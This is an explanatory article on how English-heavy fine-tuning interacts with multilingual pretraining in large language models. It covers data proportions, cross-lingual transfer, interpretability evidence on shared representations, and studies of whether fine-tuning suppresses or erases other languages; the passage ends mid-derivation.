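# English Fine-Tuning and Multilingual Pretraining in Large Language Models

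## What is the gap between English fine-tuning and multilingual pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Developers first train the model on a very large body of text in many languages, mostly from the web. They then train it further on a much smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should reply. English usually dominates the smaller set, often more heavily than the larger one. People nevertheless use the finished assistant in French, Hindi, Swahili and many other languages, which the final training hardly covered.

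The effects of this mismatch vary. Some skills that developers teach in English appear in other languages with no further training. In other cases, the assistant replies in the wrong language or misses a fact it gives correctly in English. A shortage of pretraining text can cause very similar failures, and much of the research on the subject is about telling the two causes apart.

### What each training stage teaches

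Pretraining comes first and takes nearly all of the computing. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numerical weights, so that the network gives a higher probability to the actual next token in each passage of unlabelled text. Grammar, vocabulary and many facts help the network predict trillions of tokens, and Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Datasets for Large Language Models* that the parameters come to store this knowledge. The result, called a base model, may answer a question or continue with more questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report on a family of models whose parameters anyone can download, says the base model has "a rich understanding of language" but does not yet follow instructions.

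Post-training is everything after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts paired with the replies it should give. The task is still next-token prediction, but developers commonly count errors only on the reply. Meta did so for Llama 3, and so did the Barcelona Supercomputing Center for Salamandra, a family of models for 35 European languages. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the tuned versions may be no more capable overall than the base models, but they follow prompts considerably better and produce less harmful content. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Salamandra took 49 days on up to 128 nodes of a supercomputer, while fine-tuning it took 16 hours on eight nodes.

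Preference tuning uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. Human annotators or another model mark one reply as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other. Meta alternated SFT and preference tuning over six rounds, taking many of the new SFT replies from the model's own best-scoring outputs. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), a report on an open Swiss model, describes using SFT to get the model to follow instructions and preference tuning to shape helpfulness, honesty, safety and refusal. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a maths problem, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely.

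Given these roles, a missing fact suggests a fault in pretraining, while a missing refusal or a reply in the wrong language suggests a fault in post-training. This is only a first guess, because Meta also saw strong gains in coding and reasoning during post-training.

### How much of each stage is English

Few developers publish the language make-up of both their pretraining and fine-tuning data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives Llama 3.1 a score of zero for language composition because Meta described software that sorts documents into 176 languages but did not report the proportions. Meta did publish broad categories, and the Salamandra and Apertus teams disclosed more.

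| Model | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8% of tokens in a "multilingual" category | 3.01% of examples multilingual | 5.19% of comparisons multilingual |
| Salamandra (2B and 7B) | English 41.7% of words, code 5.8%, 34 other languages 52.5% | English 67.2% of instructions, five other languages 32.8% | None |
| Apertus | About 40% non-English | 34.2% of examples "multilingual", 22.5% "regional" | Prompts mainly from the OLMo 2 preference mix |

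Meta reported that just over 5% of the pretraining data for its first Llama 3 models, released in April 2024, was non-English. That data covered more than 30 languages, in which Meta said it did not expect the models to perform as well as in English. For Llama 3.1, released three months later, multilingual text made up 8% of the pretraining data, or roughly 1.2 trillion tokens. The multilingual share of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples was less than half of that, and because those examples were shorter than average, they made up only about 1.9% of SFT tokens. The gap is even clearer in the April models, which Meta pretrained on multilingual text but intended for use in English. *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models* (Aggarwal, Damle et al., 2024) describes the 8-billion-parameter Instruct version as primarily non-multilingual.

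Salamandra has a wider gap, though it started from a very different point. English makes up less than half of its pretraining text but two thirds of its instruction data (183,265 of 272,869 examples). The remaining instructions are in Spanish, Catalan, Portuguese, Basque and Galician. The instruction set lists no examples for the other 29 pretraining languages, including French, which supplies 6.6% of the pretraining words, more than any language except English and Spanish. This was partly deliberate. The team had tried tuning on all the open data it could find for every pretraining language, but dropped the idea when results got worse in the languages it cared about most.

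Apertus is a counter-example. Its pretraining corpus covers 1,811 languages and its post-training data covers 149. More than half of its SFT examples fall into the multilingual and regional categories, though those labels only roughly indicate the non-English share, since the Romansh material, for instance, includes translations to and from English. Most of the prompts in its preference stage, however, come from a collection for OLMo 2, an English-oriented project. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) also pairs a multilingual pretraining corpus with a multilingual instruction set. A developer can therefore avoid most of the mismatch, at least in SFT, but such projects remain exceptions. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-SFT* that SFT datasets in general "remain overwhelmingly English-centric".

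Pretraining is itself less multilingual than lists of supported languages suggest. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists 19 languages in its multilingual data, but *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that this data is only 5% of the mixture. The German–English project adapted NVIDIA's recipe and raised German alone to 7.2% of its main pretraining phase. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a corpus of 36 trillion tokens covering 119 languages and dialects.

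Outsiders have to estimate how much of each language is in the pretraining data of models like Qwen3. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) had each base model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and ran a language identifier over the output, assuming that it reflects the training text. English made up 92.3% of the output for Llama 3.1, 74.9% for Gemma 3 and 73.4% for Qwen3, compared with 43.0% of a sample of Common Crawl, the public web archive that is the source of much pretraining text. Another 22.8% of Qwen3's output was Chinese, which leaves under 4% for all other languages.

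These estimates can be checked against Llama 2, whose true language proportions Meta had published. The estimated ranking of languages correlated with the real one at 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes. This supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages, although the Llama 3.1 estimate is close to Meta's own 8%. Takase and Honda also tried the method on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and got lower correlations, 0.62 and 0.60, so post-training shifts the language mix of a model's output away from its pretraining mix.

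### How English examples change French replies

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on at one stage and the data it meets at another stage or in use. Here the languages differ twice: between pretraining and fine-tuning, and again between fine-tuning and use. The fine-tuning objective makes the consequence precise. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $L_\ell$ for its average prediction error (the loss) on replies in language $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ for that language's share of the fine-tuning data. Training lowers the weighted sum

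$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\ell} w_\ell \, L_\ell(\theta).$$

With English-only data, English has a weight of 1 and every other language has a weight of 0. The French error therefore drops out of the sum, and the optimiser makes the same updates whether French replies are getting better or worse.

French replies change all the same, because the same parameters produce them. Suppose the optimiser takes one small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that lowers the English error fastest. The French error then changes by approximately

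$$\Delta L_{\text{French}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{French}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{English}},$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ lists how strongly the error responds to each parameter. If the two languages benefit from moving the same parameters in the same direction, the product is positive and French improves without a single French example. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. If the two pull in opposite directions, French gets worse. If they had no parameters in common, the product would be zero and French would stay as it was. One training run can do all of this at once for different behaviours, so that an assistant learns to follow instructions in French while drifting towards English replies.

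Suppose a base model answers French prompts in French 95% of the time. The log-odds of a French reply, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of any other reply, are ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Suppose also that English-only fine-tuning adds a shift of 4 towards English on every prompt, whatever its language. The log-odds of a French reply then fall to 2.94 − 4 = −1.06, a probability of about 26%, even though the fine-tuning data contained no French examples.

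The training metrics would not show this problem. If the same model initially answered English prompts in English 95% of the time, the shift would raise that to 99.9%, and the measured loss would improve. The harm to another language would depend on the base model's starting rate. If the model originally replied in the right language 99.9% of the time, the same shift would lower that to about 95%, but if it started at 80%, the rate would fall to 7%.

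The result in the example depends on the shift being common to all prompts. A network can instead learn to give English replies only to English prompts, in which case the French rate would stay at 95%. Experiments are needed to show how much of what fine-tuning teaches applies to all languages and how much applies only to English. The arithmetic does suggest why a few French examples might have a large effect. At the end of the invented run, one French example would push against the common shift with a force of 0.74 (one minus the probability of the correct reply language), while each English example would push the other way with a force of about 0.001.

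### Three explanations for a failure, and how to test them

A tuned model may fail in a language because pretraining contained too little of the relevant fact, skill or language for the model to learn it. Alternatively, the base model may have learned and shown the behaviour, but fine-tuning then suppressed it, so that it no longer appears in the output. The model may also hold the knowledge in its parameters and retrieve it when asked in English, but not when asked the same question in the other language. Three comparisons help to separate these cases.

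| Explanation | Base model, same language | Same model, question in English | Multilingual instead of English-only tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Fails | Fails | Little change, unless the new examples contain the missing material |
| Suppressed by fine-tuning | Succeeds | Usually succeeds | Behaviour returns |
| Not retrieved from that language | Fails | Succeeds | Hard to predict |

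On JAQKET, a test of knowledge about Japan, Takase and Honda measured 48.4 for the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, and 49.9 for the tuned version, so post-training evidently did not cause the weakness. Sarashina2.2-3B, a Japanese model with about a tenth of the parameters, scored 68.2. Takase and Honda estimate that it was trained on about 2.3 trillion Japanese tokens, compared with 144 billion for the Qwen model. Across the models they tested, scores on Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the compute used to train on Japanese text, though with considerable scatter. These results suggest that the Qwen model never acquired the knowledge.

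Other scores for the same pair of models suggest a different conclusion. On NIILC, a set of encyclopaedic questions in Japanese, the score fell from 35.4 before post-training to 26.8 after it, a loss that scarce pretraining text cannot explain. On school maths problems, the Japanese score fell from 82.4 to 76.0, but the English score on the same problems also fell, from 92.0 to 87.2, so most of the Japanese drop was not specific to Japanese. Comparing a base model with its tuned version therefore requires English scores as a control. It also requires care with prompts, because a base model may fail a question only because the prompt lacks worked examples showing the format of the answer.

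Post-training changes many things besides language, so even a clear drop in performance from the base model to the tuned model does not prove that English examples caused it. Isolating the effect of language requires comparing two models tuned from the same base, with the content of their examples matched as closely as possible. Baiamonte and colleagues did this by tuning on the same source datasets in English and in five languages. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) compared English-only with bilingual tuning and found that bilingual tuning did better in 74% of configurations. When a multilingual version does better, the added examples may have brought out an ability the model already had, or they may have taught it something new. The second explanation is less plausible when there are fewer examples.

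Changing the language of part of the prompt can test for poor retrieval. Qwen3-32B solved 95.6% of the maths problems in English, but 77.6% of the same problems in Japanese when the worked examples in the prompt had Japanese solutions. When Takase and Honda kept the questions in Japanese but wrote the example solutions in English, the score rose to 87.2%. This closed roughly half of the gap, so that half cannot have come from missing mathematical skill or failure to understand the question. The same change did not help the tuned Qwen2.5-32B, whose Japanese score fell from 76.0% to 71.2%. Distinguishing poor retrieval from suppression also requires testing the base model, because both leave a tuned model's English performance intact.

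When a model loses a behaviour after tuning, the internal structure behind it may survive but go unused (suppression) or may be gone (erasure), and the loss alone does not show which. Internal measurements can differ from what the output suggests. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) tested whether instruction tuning makes English more dominant in a model's intermediate layers and found little systematic shift.

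The base model is also becoming a less clear reference point, because developers now mix instruction-style examples into pretraining. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists synthetic SFT-style data among its pretraining categories, and the German–English model was trained on about 1.57 trillion tokens of such material in its first phase, nearly as much as its German text. Salamandra's final pretraining phase included prompts and completions in most of its languages, many of them machine translations. Because such base models have in effect already had some fine-tuning, comparing them with their tuned versions measures what the last stage added and may understate the full effect of English instruction data.

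## How does a skill taught in English reach other languages?

English fine-tuning can improve French replies where the two languages share parameters, and studies of activity inside language models suggest that they often do. Sentences with the same meaning produce partly similar activity in a model's middle layers, whatever their language, so training that changes how those layers process an English request also changes how they process the French version. Researchers disagree about whether this shared activity is essentially English or belongs to no particular language. Direct tests show that much of an assistant's behaviour carries over from English-only tuning, but the amount depends on the starting model, the data and the training settings.

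### From a French question to a French answer

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds an adjustment. If $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $j$, then

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right),$$

where $f_j$ is the calculation that layer $j$ performs on that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

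Researchers have proposed that models process multilingual text in three stages. Suppose the prompt is the French for "the opposite of small is". Early layers combine word fragments and represent what the words mean in context. Middle layers compute the concept of largeness, using components that the model also uses for other languages. Late layers convert that concept into the French word "grand".

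Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found this pattern in small models they trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They used an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to break each model's activity into separate features, then measured how evenly each feature responded to the five languages. Features in the early and late layers tended to favour particular languages, while those in the middle layers responded more evenly. The pattern appeared in 12-layer models and in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, but not in 4-layer models. Late features also helped to set the output language. When the team switched off the late features for one language and added those for another, the model ranked words in the second language higher, although getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustment.

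A simplified calculation shows why English training would then affect French. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and that the input is the sum of a part for meaning, $c$, and a part for language, so that $h_{\text{EN}} = c + \ell_{\text{EN}}$ and $h_{\text{FR}} = c + \ell_{\text{FR}}$. One training step on the English sentence changes the matrix by $\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta\,h_{\text{EN}}^{\top}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the gradient of the error with respect to the layer's output. For the French sentence, the layer's output then changes by

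$$\Delta W\,h_{\text{FR}} = -\eta\,(h_{\text{EN}} \cdot h_{\text{FR}})\,\delta.$$

If the three parts are at right angles to one another, the product in brackets equals $|c|^2$. The corresponding factor for the English sentence itself is $|c|^2 + |\ell_{\text{EN}}|^2$. If the squared lengths are 3 for meaning and 1 for language, French gets three quarters of the change that English gets. In a layer where those values are reversed, it gets one quarter. English tuning should therefore carry over best where it alters layers that mostly represent meaning. Whether the change improves the French reply depends on whether that reply needed the same correction.

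### Reading and altering the intermediate layers

The logit lens is the simplest way to look inside a model. It applies the unembedding matrix to the vector from an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last, to show which tokens would come out. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used it on Llama 2, whose pretraining text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Each prompt had one obvious answer. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and ended with the French word "fleur". In the 80-layer version, the first 40 layers gave no clear answer, layers 41 to 70 favoured the English word "flower", and only the last ten favoured the Chinese word.

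Wendler and colleagues proposed that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because English dominated pretraining. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back, because much of the content of the middle-layer vectors lay in directions that hardly affect the choice of the next token. The logit lens can only produce tokens from the vocabulary, so it would attach a word to a concept even if the concept belonged to no language.

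Activation patching copies activity from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) prompted the smallest Llama 2 model for "book" in Italian and, separately, for "lemon" in Chinese. They then replaced the last token's vector in the second prompt with the one from the first. When they did this in the first dozen layers, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". In roughly the next five layers, the swap produced the Italian for "lemon", and in later layers the Italian for "book". In this task the model evidently determined the output language before the concept, and the experimenters could change one without changing the other.

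Dumas and colleagues also averaged a word's internal representation over prompts in five input languages and inserted the average into a French-to-Chinese prompt. Translation improved, both in Llama 2 and in several other models, including the deliberately multilingual Aya 23. If each language had its own version of the concept, averaging should have muddled it. They point out that shared concepts would explain why instruction tuning in English generalises to other languages. Their experiments used simple words, though, so they are weaker evidence about ideas that languages divide up differently.

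### Is the shared space English?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their key decisions in a space close to English. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which its developers trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs generally appeared in English more often than grammatical words such as articles and prepositions.

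Schut and colleagues' other main evidence comes from steering vectors. A steering vector is the difference between a model's activity on two kinds of text, such as sentences about love and sentences about hate. Adding it to the model's activity pushes the output towards one of the topics. Schut and colleagues found that vectors made from English text steered output in other languages better than vectors made from the output language itself. They argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens readings because the experiment changes what the model writes. However, English vectors might also work better because the model has seen more English and represents its words more precisely.

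Other researchers see the shared space as abstract. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched 20 models for neurons (defined as single rows or columns of a weight matrix) whose removal noticeably changed the output in a given language. About 0.3% of all neurons mattered in all six test languages. Switching these off badly damaged the models, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons made little difference. In newer generations of a model family, the shared neurons became more numerous relative to the language-specific ones, and each of them mattered more. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of thought that is not tied to any language. However, neurons that matter in every language could still be part of a system biased towards English, so the amount of sharing does not establish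 whether the shared space is abstract.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, make a related proposal about translation. An interlingua is an intermediate representation that serves all languages. On their account, a model reads the source sentence into a common feature space and writes the target sentence from it, largely without separate machinery for each pair of languages. They tested this in several ways:

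- **Predicting translation quality.** Scores on general-knowledge questions in the two languages explained 73.9% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's translation quality. Adding a term for the interaction between the languages raised this only to 74.1%.
- **Removing components.** Many of the attention heads (parts that move information between tokens) that mattered most for translation were the same across 56 translation directions. Removing the most helpful ones also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions within a single language.
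- **Training without translations.** Further training on text that was mostly Xhosa, with no paired translations, raised Llama's Xhosa-to-English score from 16.84 to 24.81 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Training on paired Xhosa and English sentences raised it to 24.88. In a second model, TinyAya 3B, unpaired text achieved 73% of the gain from paired text.

These results are evidence against a separate mechanism for each language pair, but they do not rule out English as the common intermediary, because a model that translated everything through English would also need only one reading skill and one writing skill per language.

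Changing the pretraining languages is a better way to separate the two accounts. Harrasse and colleagues varied the share of English from 90% down to 20%, and trained another model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English. All of the 12-layer models developed a shared middle region, so English is not necessary for one to form. But the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the share of English increased. It seems that multilingual training produces a shared space anyway, and that the dominant language then shifts that space toward itself. If so, both accounts are partly right, though these models had only about 178 million parameters. Other languages can also affect how a model represents English. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared English-only models with ones that learned English alongside a second language, and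 found that the second language changed where English concepts were located in the model's internal space.

Some of the evidence for an English space is also weaker than it looks. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a similar readout to a model given English recordings and English prompts. The leading word in the middle layers was English 52.6% of the time and Chinese 38.5%. The model was probably not translating English into Chinese to understand it, so finding a language's words in the readout is weak evidence that a model translates into that language. Schut and colleagues looked only for English equivalents, so their percentages do not show how often words from other languages appeared in the same layers.

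The middle layers can share meaning across languages and still retain information about the input's language, because a vector can carry both, as in the calculation above. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of about 200 languages a sentence was in from the activity of Llama 3.2 1B. Its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer.

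A more decisive experiment would remove the specifically English component from a large model's middle layers while it works in French, and leave the component for meaning intact. The model's French should get much worse if it depends on English as a working language, but mostly survive if the space is abstract. Researchers could also pretrain large models with different dominant languages and tune each on the same instructions in several languages. If the space is English-like because English dominates pretraining, English should be the best language for tuning only in the models where it dominates. Concepts without an English word would provide another test. Dumas and colleagues mention the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of a case they did not study.

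### Tuning on English alone

In *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024) ran an early systematic test. They tuned Llama 2 13B separately on two English datasets, Dolly (15,000 crowdsourced instructions) and LIMA (1,000 carefully selected examples). For comparison, they also tuned it on Dolly plus machine translations into French, Portuguese and Russian. Fluent speakers then scored replies to 30 instructions on a scale from 0 to 2. In each cell below, the first score is for English and the second is the average for the other three languages.

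| Score | Dolly, English only | LIMA, English only | Dolly with translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 / 1.35 | 1.60 / 0.94 | 1.79 / 1.09 |
| Correct language | 2.00 / 1.87 | 2.00 / 1.27 | 1.93 / 1.96 |
| Fluency | 2.00 / 1.81 | 1.97 / 1.25 | 2.00 / 1.82 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 / 1.46 | 1.83 / 1.16 | 1.79 / 1.24 |

After fine-tuning on English Dolly, the model gave fluent and fairly helpful replies in the other languages, usually in the language of the prompt. Its main weakness was factual accuracy. Adding translations made the model more likely to reply in the right language, but its replies became less helpful and less accurate. The model's shortfalls in helpfulness and accuracy are therefore not simply due to a lack of non-English examples, though poor machine translations may have contributed to the decline.

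TowerBase 7B, a version of Llama 2 7B with further pretraining on ten languages, helps show what pretraining contributes. After tuning on English Dolly, it scored 1.89 for replying in the correct non-English language, compared with 1.71 for the ordinary Llama 2 7B. Its replies were also slightly more fluent, but no more factually accurate.

The model fine-tuned on LIMA did nearly as well in English as the one fine-tuned on Dolly, but in other languages it often replied in English or wrote incoherently, so English tests alone can be misleading. Chirkova and Nikoulina attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. LIMA also differs from Dolly in content and leads to much longer replies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered too. With full fine-tuning on Dolly, a rate of 0.00001 worked well, but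 at ten times that rate the model began to mix languages, and at a tenth of it some replies were less relevant to the task. The study shows that fine-tuning on the same English data can transfer well or badly to other languages depending on the training settings, though it covers only widely used European languages and a model that is now several generations old.

More English data does not always help. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English hate-speech datasets into about 650,000 training examples and used them to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that already followed instructions. In the tests for other languages, they kept the instructions in English and changed only the text to analyse and details such as category names. Training on the full collection made the model worse at classifying non-English text. On HateCheck,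 a set of targeted hate-speech tests, it did worst in Arabic and Hindi. It was also notably poor at recognising slurs, which differ between languages.

A lighter version, with 1,000 examples from each dataset, did better. It was competitive with the untuned model on ordinary classification, generally better on HateCheck, and much better at rewriting toxic text in neutral words. The untuned model often translated the text into English without being instructed to, which lowered its rewriting score. Some of the improvement in rewriting may have come from doing this less often.

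The two studies are compatible because they varied the amount of data over different ranges. Chirkova and Nikoulina used 1,000 to 15,000 varied examples with a base model, while Edman and colleagues used roughly 36,000 to 650,000 examples on one specialised subject with an instruction-tuned model. Training on English examples may first teach a model general behaviour that applies in every language, and then increasingly teach it details that apply only to English. Neither study tested this explanation directly. The starting model also matters. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) found that transfer after English-centric post-training in mathematics was unstable and depended on the model's initial state.

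Very small changes to a model can be enough to transfer a skill from English to other languages. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (Snegha A, Sen and colleagues, 2025) studied methods such as prefix tuning, which keeps a model's existing weights fixed and trains a few extra vectors that its layers use alongside the prompt. The models were trained on English and tested on more than 35 other languages. With only 1.23 million trained parameters, prefix tuning produced consistent improvements across several benchmarks. So few parameters could hardly store a separate version of each skill for every language, which suggests that the base model already had most of what it needed.

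### English examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a task from worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested which language those examples should be in, using four examples per prompt, 18 languages, seven tasks and six models with up to 4 billion parameters. English was the worst choice in about 16% of their experiments. Chance alone would put it last less than 10% of the time, since each task covered 7 to 18 languages, and one might expect English to do better than chance given how much of it the models had seen. Examples in the same language as the question were the best choice only about 24% of the time.

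Philippy and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.93 between how well models perform in a language and how useful that language is as a source of examples. This figure is less informative than it looks, because a language's score as a source excludes questions in that language. Excluding English questions, which are the easiest, lowers the average for English, while excluding Swahili questions, which are among the hardest, raises the average for Swahili. This method would produce a correlation close to −1 even if the language of the examples made no difference. Comparing sources for one target language at a time, as in the 16% figure, avoids the problem.

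Size may matter too. Philippy and colleagues tested only small models, and larger ones may respond differently to the language of the examples.

English data may work well for fine-tuning even where English examples work badly in a prompt. Examples in a prompt show the model what the task is without changing its parameters. Philippy and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that English examples may trigger many familiar patterns from pretraining that distract from the task, while examples in less familiar languages make the model rely more on what the examples have in common. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, often using thousands of examples, and its effect on another language depends on how much the model's internal activity overlaps for the two languages and how far both need the same corrections. English also has far more good training examples than most languages. Earlier research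 found that fine-tuning transfers better between similar languages, but Philippy and colleagues found no consistent benefit from similarity when the examples were in the prompt, which suggests that the two methods work differently.

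## Does English-only fine-tuning erase other languages or only silence them?

English-only fine-tuning first stops a model from producing other languages (suppression), and if it continues long enough, it can also destroy the internal structure behind them (erasure). A little French training can restore suppressed French almost immediately, but a model whose French has been erased may take nearly as long to relearn it as a model that had never seen French would take to learn it. The clearest evidence comes from very small models, and it is much less certain how soon erasure would begin in a full-sized assistant.

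### A grammar with half its rules removed

Nobody can list everything a model has learned about French, so it is hard to tell how much of that knowledge survives fine-tuning. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each sequence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. Every symbol has six possible pairs, which work like synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. No two symbols share a pair, so there is only one correct way to read a sequence.

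Luo and colleagues trained a four-layer network with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token in this language. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol. The fine-tuning data added no new rules and did not explicitly penalize the deleted ones, which never appeared. Each sequence involves 15 choices of pair, so only one in $2^{15}$ of the original sequences, or about one in 33,000, would have used only the remaining pairs. This resembles English-only tuning because the model first learns several ways to express the same thing and is then trained on only some of them.

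The researchers tracked the deleted rules in three ways. First, they had the model generate thousands of sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. Second, they checked whether it still recognised deleted pairs as synonyms. They took a sequence $x$, replaced one part of it with a deleted synonym to get $Rx$, and compared the model's internal vectors for the two:

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{h}(x)\cdot\hat{h}(Rx)\right].$$

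Here $\hat{h}$ is the model's last internal vector before it predicts the final token, rescaled to a standard range, and $d$ is the vector's number of entries. A score near 1 means the model treats the two versions as equivalent. Third, they gave the model a context full of deleted rules and measured how well it predicted a final token that followed the kept rules. This is like reading a passage in French and continuing it in English.

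At the start of fine-tuning, about half of the rules in the model's output were deleted ones, but that share soon fell to nearly zero. For orders of magnitude more steps, $q$ stayed close to 1 and the model still predicted well from contexts that contained deleted rules, even though it hardly ever produced those rules itself. Both measures eventually deteriorated at about the same time. Before then, when Luo and colleagues supplied the first half of a sequence with deleted rules in it, the model usually interpreted that half correctly but still wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules.

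The model suppressed the lowest rules first, changing how it paired neighbouring tokens, and changed the choice at the top of the tree last. The time this took grew roughly as $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of pairs kept for each symbol and $\ell$ is the level of the rule, counted from the bottom. With three pairs kept, the top level should take $3^{4/2}/3^{1/2}$, or about 5.2, times as many steps as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues attribute the delay to a weaker training signal, because a choice high in the tree only slightly affects the probability of any one token. Their derivation strictly applies only to the bottom level, although the measured times fit the formula at all four. By the same reasoning, a model should drop a language quickly, since the choice between English and French strongly affects which words come next.

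### English and French in one small model

Luo and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text. They collected web documents in English and French, machine-translated every sentence into the other language, and rebuilt each document by choosing the language of each sentence at random. They pretrained an 8-layer model with about 34 million parameters on this mixture, then fine-tuned it on English documents alone for 100,000 steps of 32,768 tokens each.

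French sentences almost disappeared from the model's free writing well before step 100. To test whether the model still represented the meaning of French, the researchers compared its internal vector for a French sentence with its vector for the same sentence with most of the words shuffled. If it did, the two vectors should differ. They became much more alike only after about 100 steps. Around the same point, relevant context began to help the model's French predictions less. Until then, replacing the preceding sentences with unrelated ones had hurt its French predictions as much as its English ones. By the end of fine-tuning, the replacement made almost as little difference as it did for a model never trained on French.

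The most practical test was to put French back into the training data. After 100 steps of English fine-tuning, the model's French predictions returned to their original level almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, recovery took almost as long as for a model pretrained only on English. By this test, French went from silenced to erased somewhere between 100 and 1,000 steps, and the other measurements put the change closer to 100. A hundred steps is about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining data.

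Relearning can slow without erasure, though. In the artificial grammar, it began to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less probable and relearning had to reverse this. The French result is more convincing evidence of erasure because the slow recovery coincides with changes in the internal measurements.

The same sequence occurred with English and Turkish, which differ far more in syntax than English and French. It also occurred when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on French or Turkish alone: the model stopped producing English, and its English ability then decayed. So any language missing from the fine-tuning data is at risk, including English.

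Luo and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary English documents rather than the prompts and replies used to train a real assistant. Their pretraining documents also switched language at random, so a French sentence did not make another French sentence more likely to follow. Most real French text continues in French, and a model trained on it may be slower to stop answering French prompts in French. They ran the fine-tuning with only one random seed.

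A network may keep traces of a language it can no longer use, so erasure can be a matter of degree. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition models on one language, then switched them abruptly to another. In a model that moved from German to French, German accuracy fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates, about what the decoder scored on scrambled audio (25.4%). But models with early exposure to a language relearned it 14% faster than models without that exposure learned it, and they still had an advantage over models that had started with a related language. The traces were mainly in the lowest layers, which process basic features of sound. Text models have no direct counterpart to those layers, so they may keep less.

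### Why erasure takes longer than suppression

Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales its updates so that each parameter moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a parameter moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If they point in random directions, most of them cancel and it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Covering a distance $D$ therefore takes

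$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta} \qquad\text{or}\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

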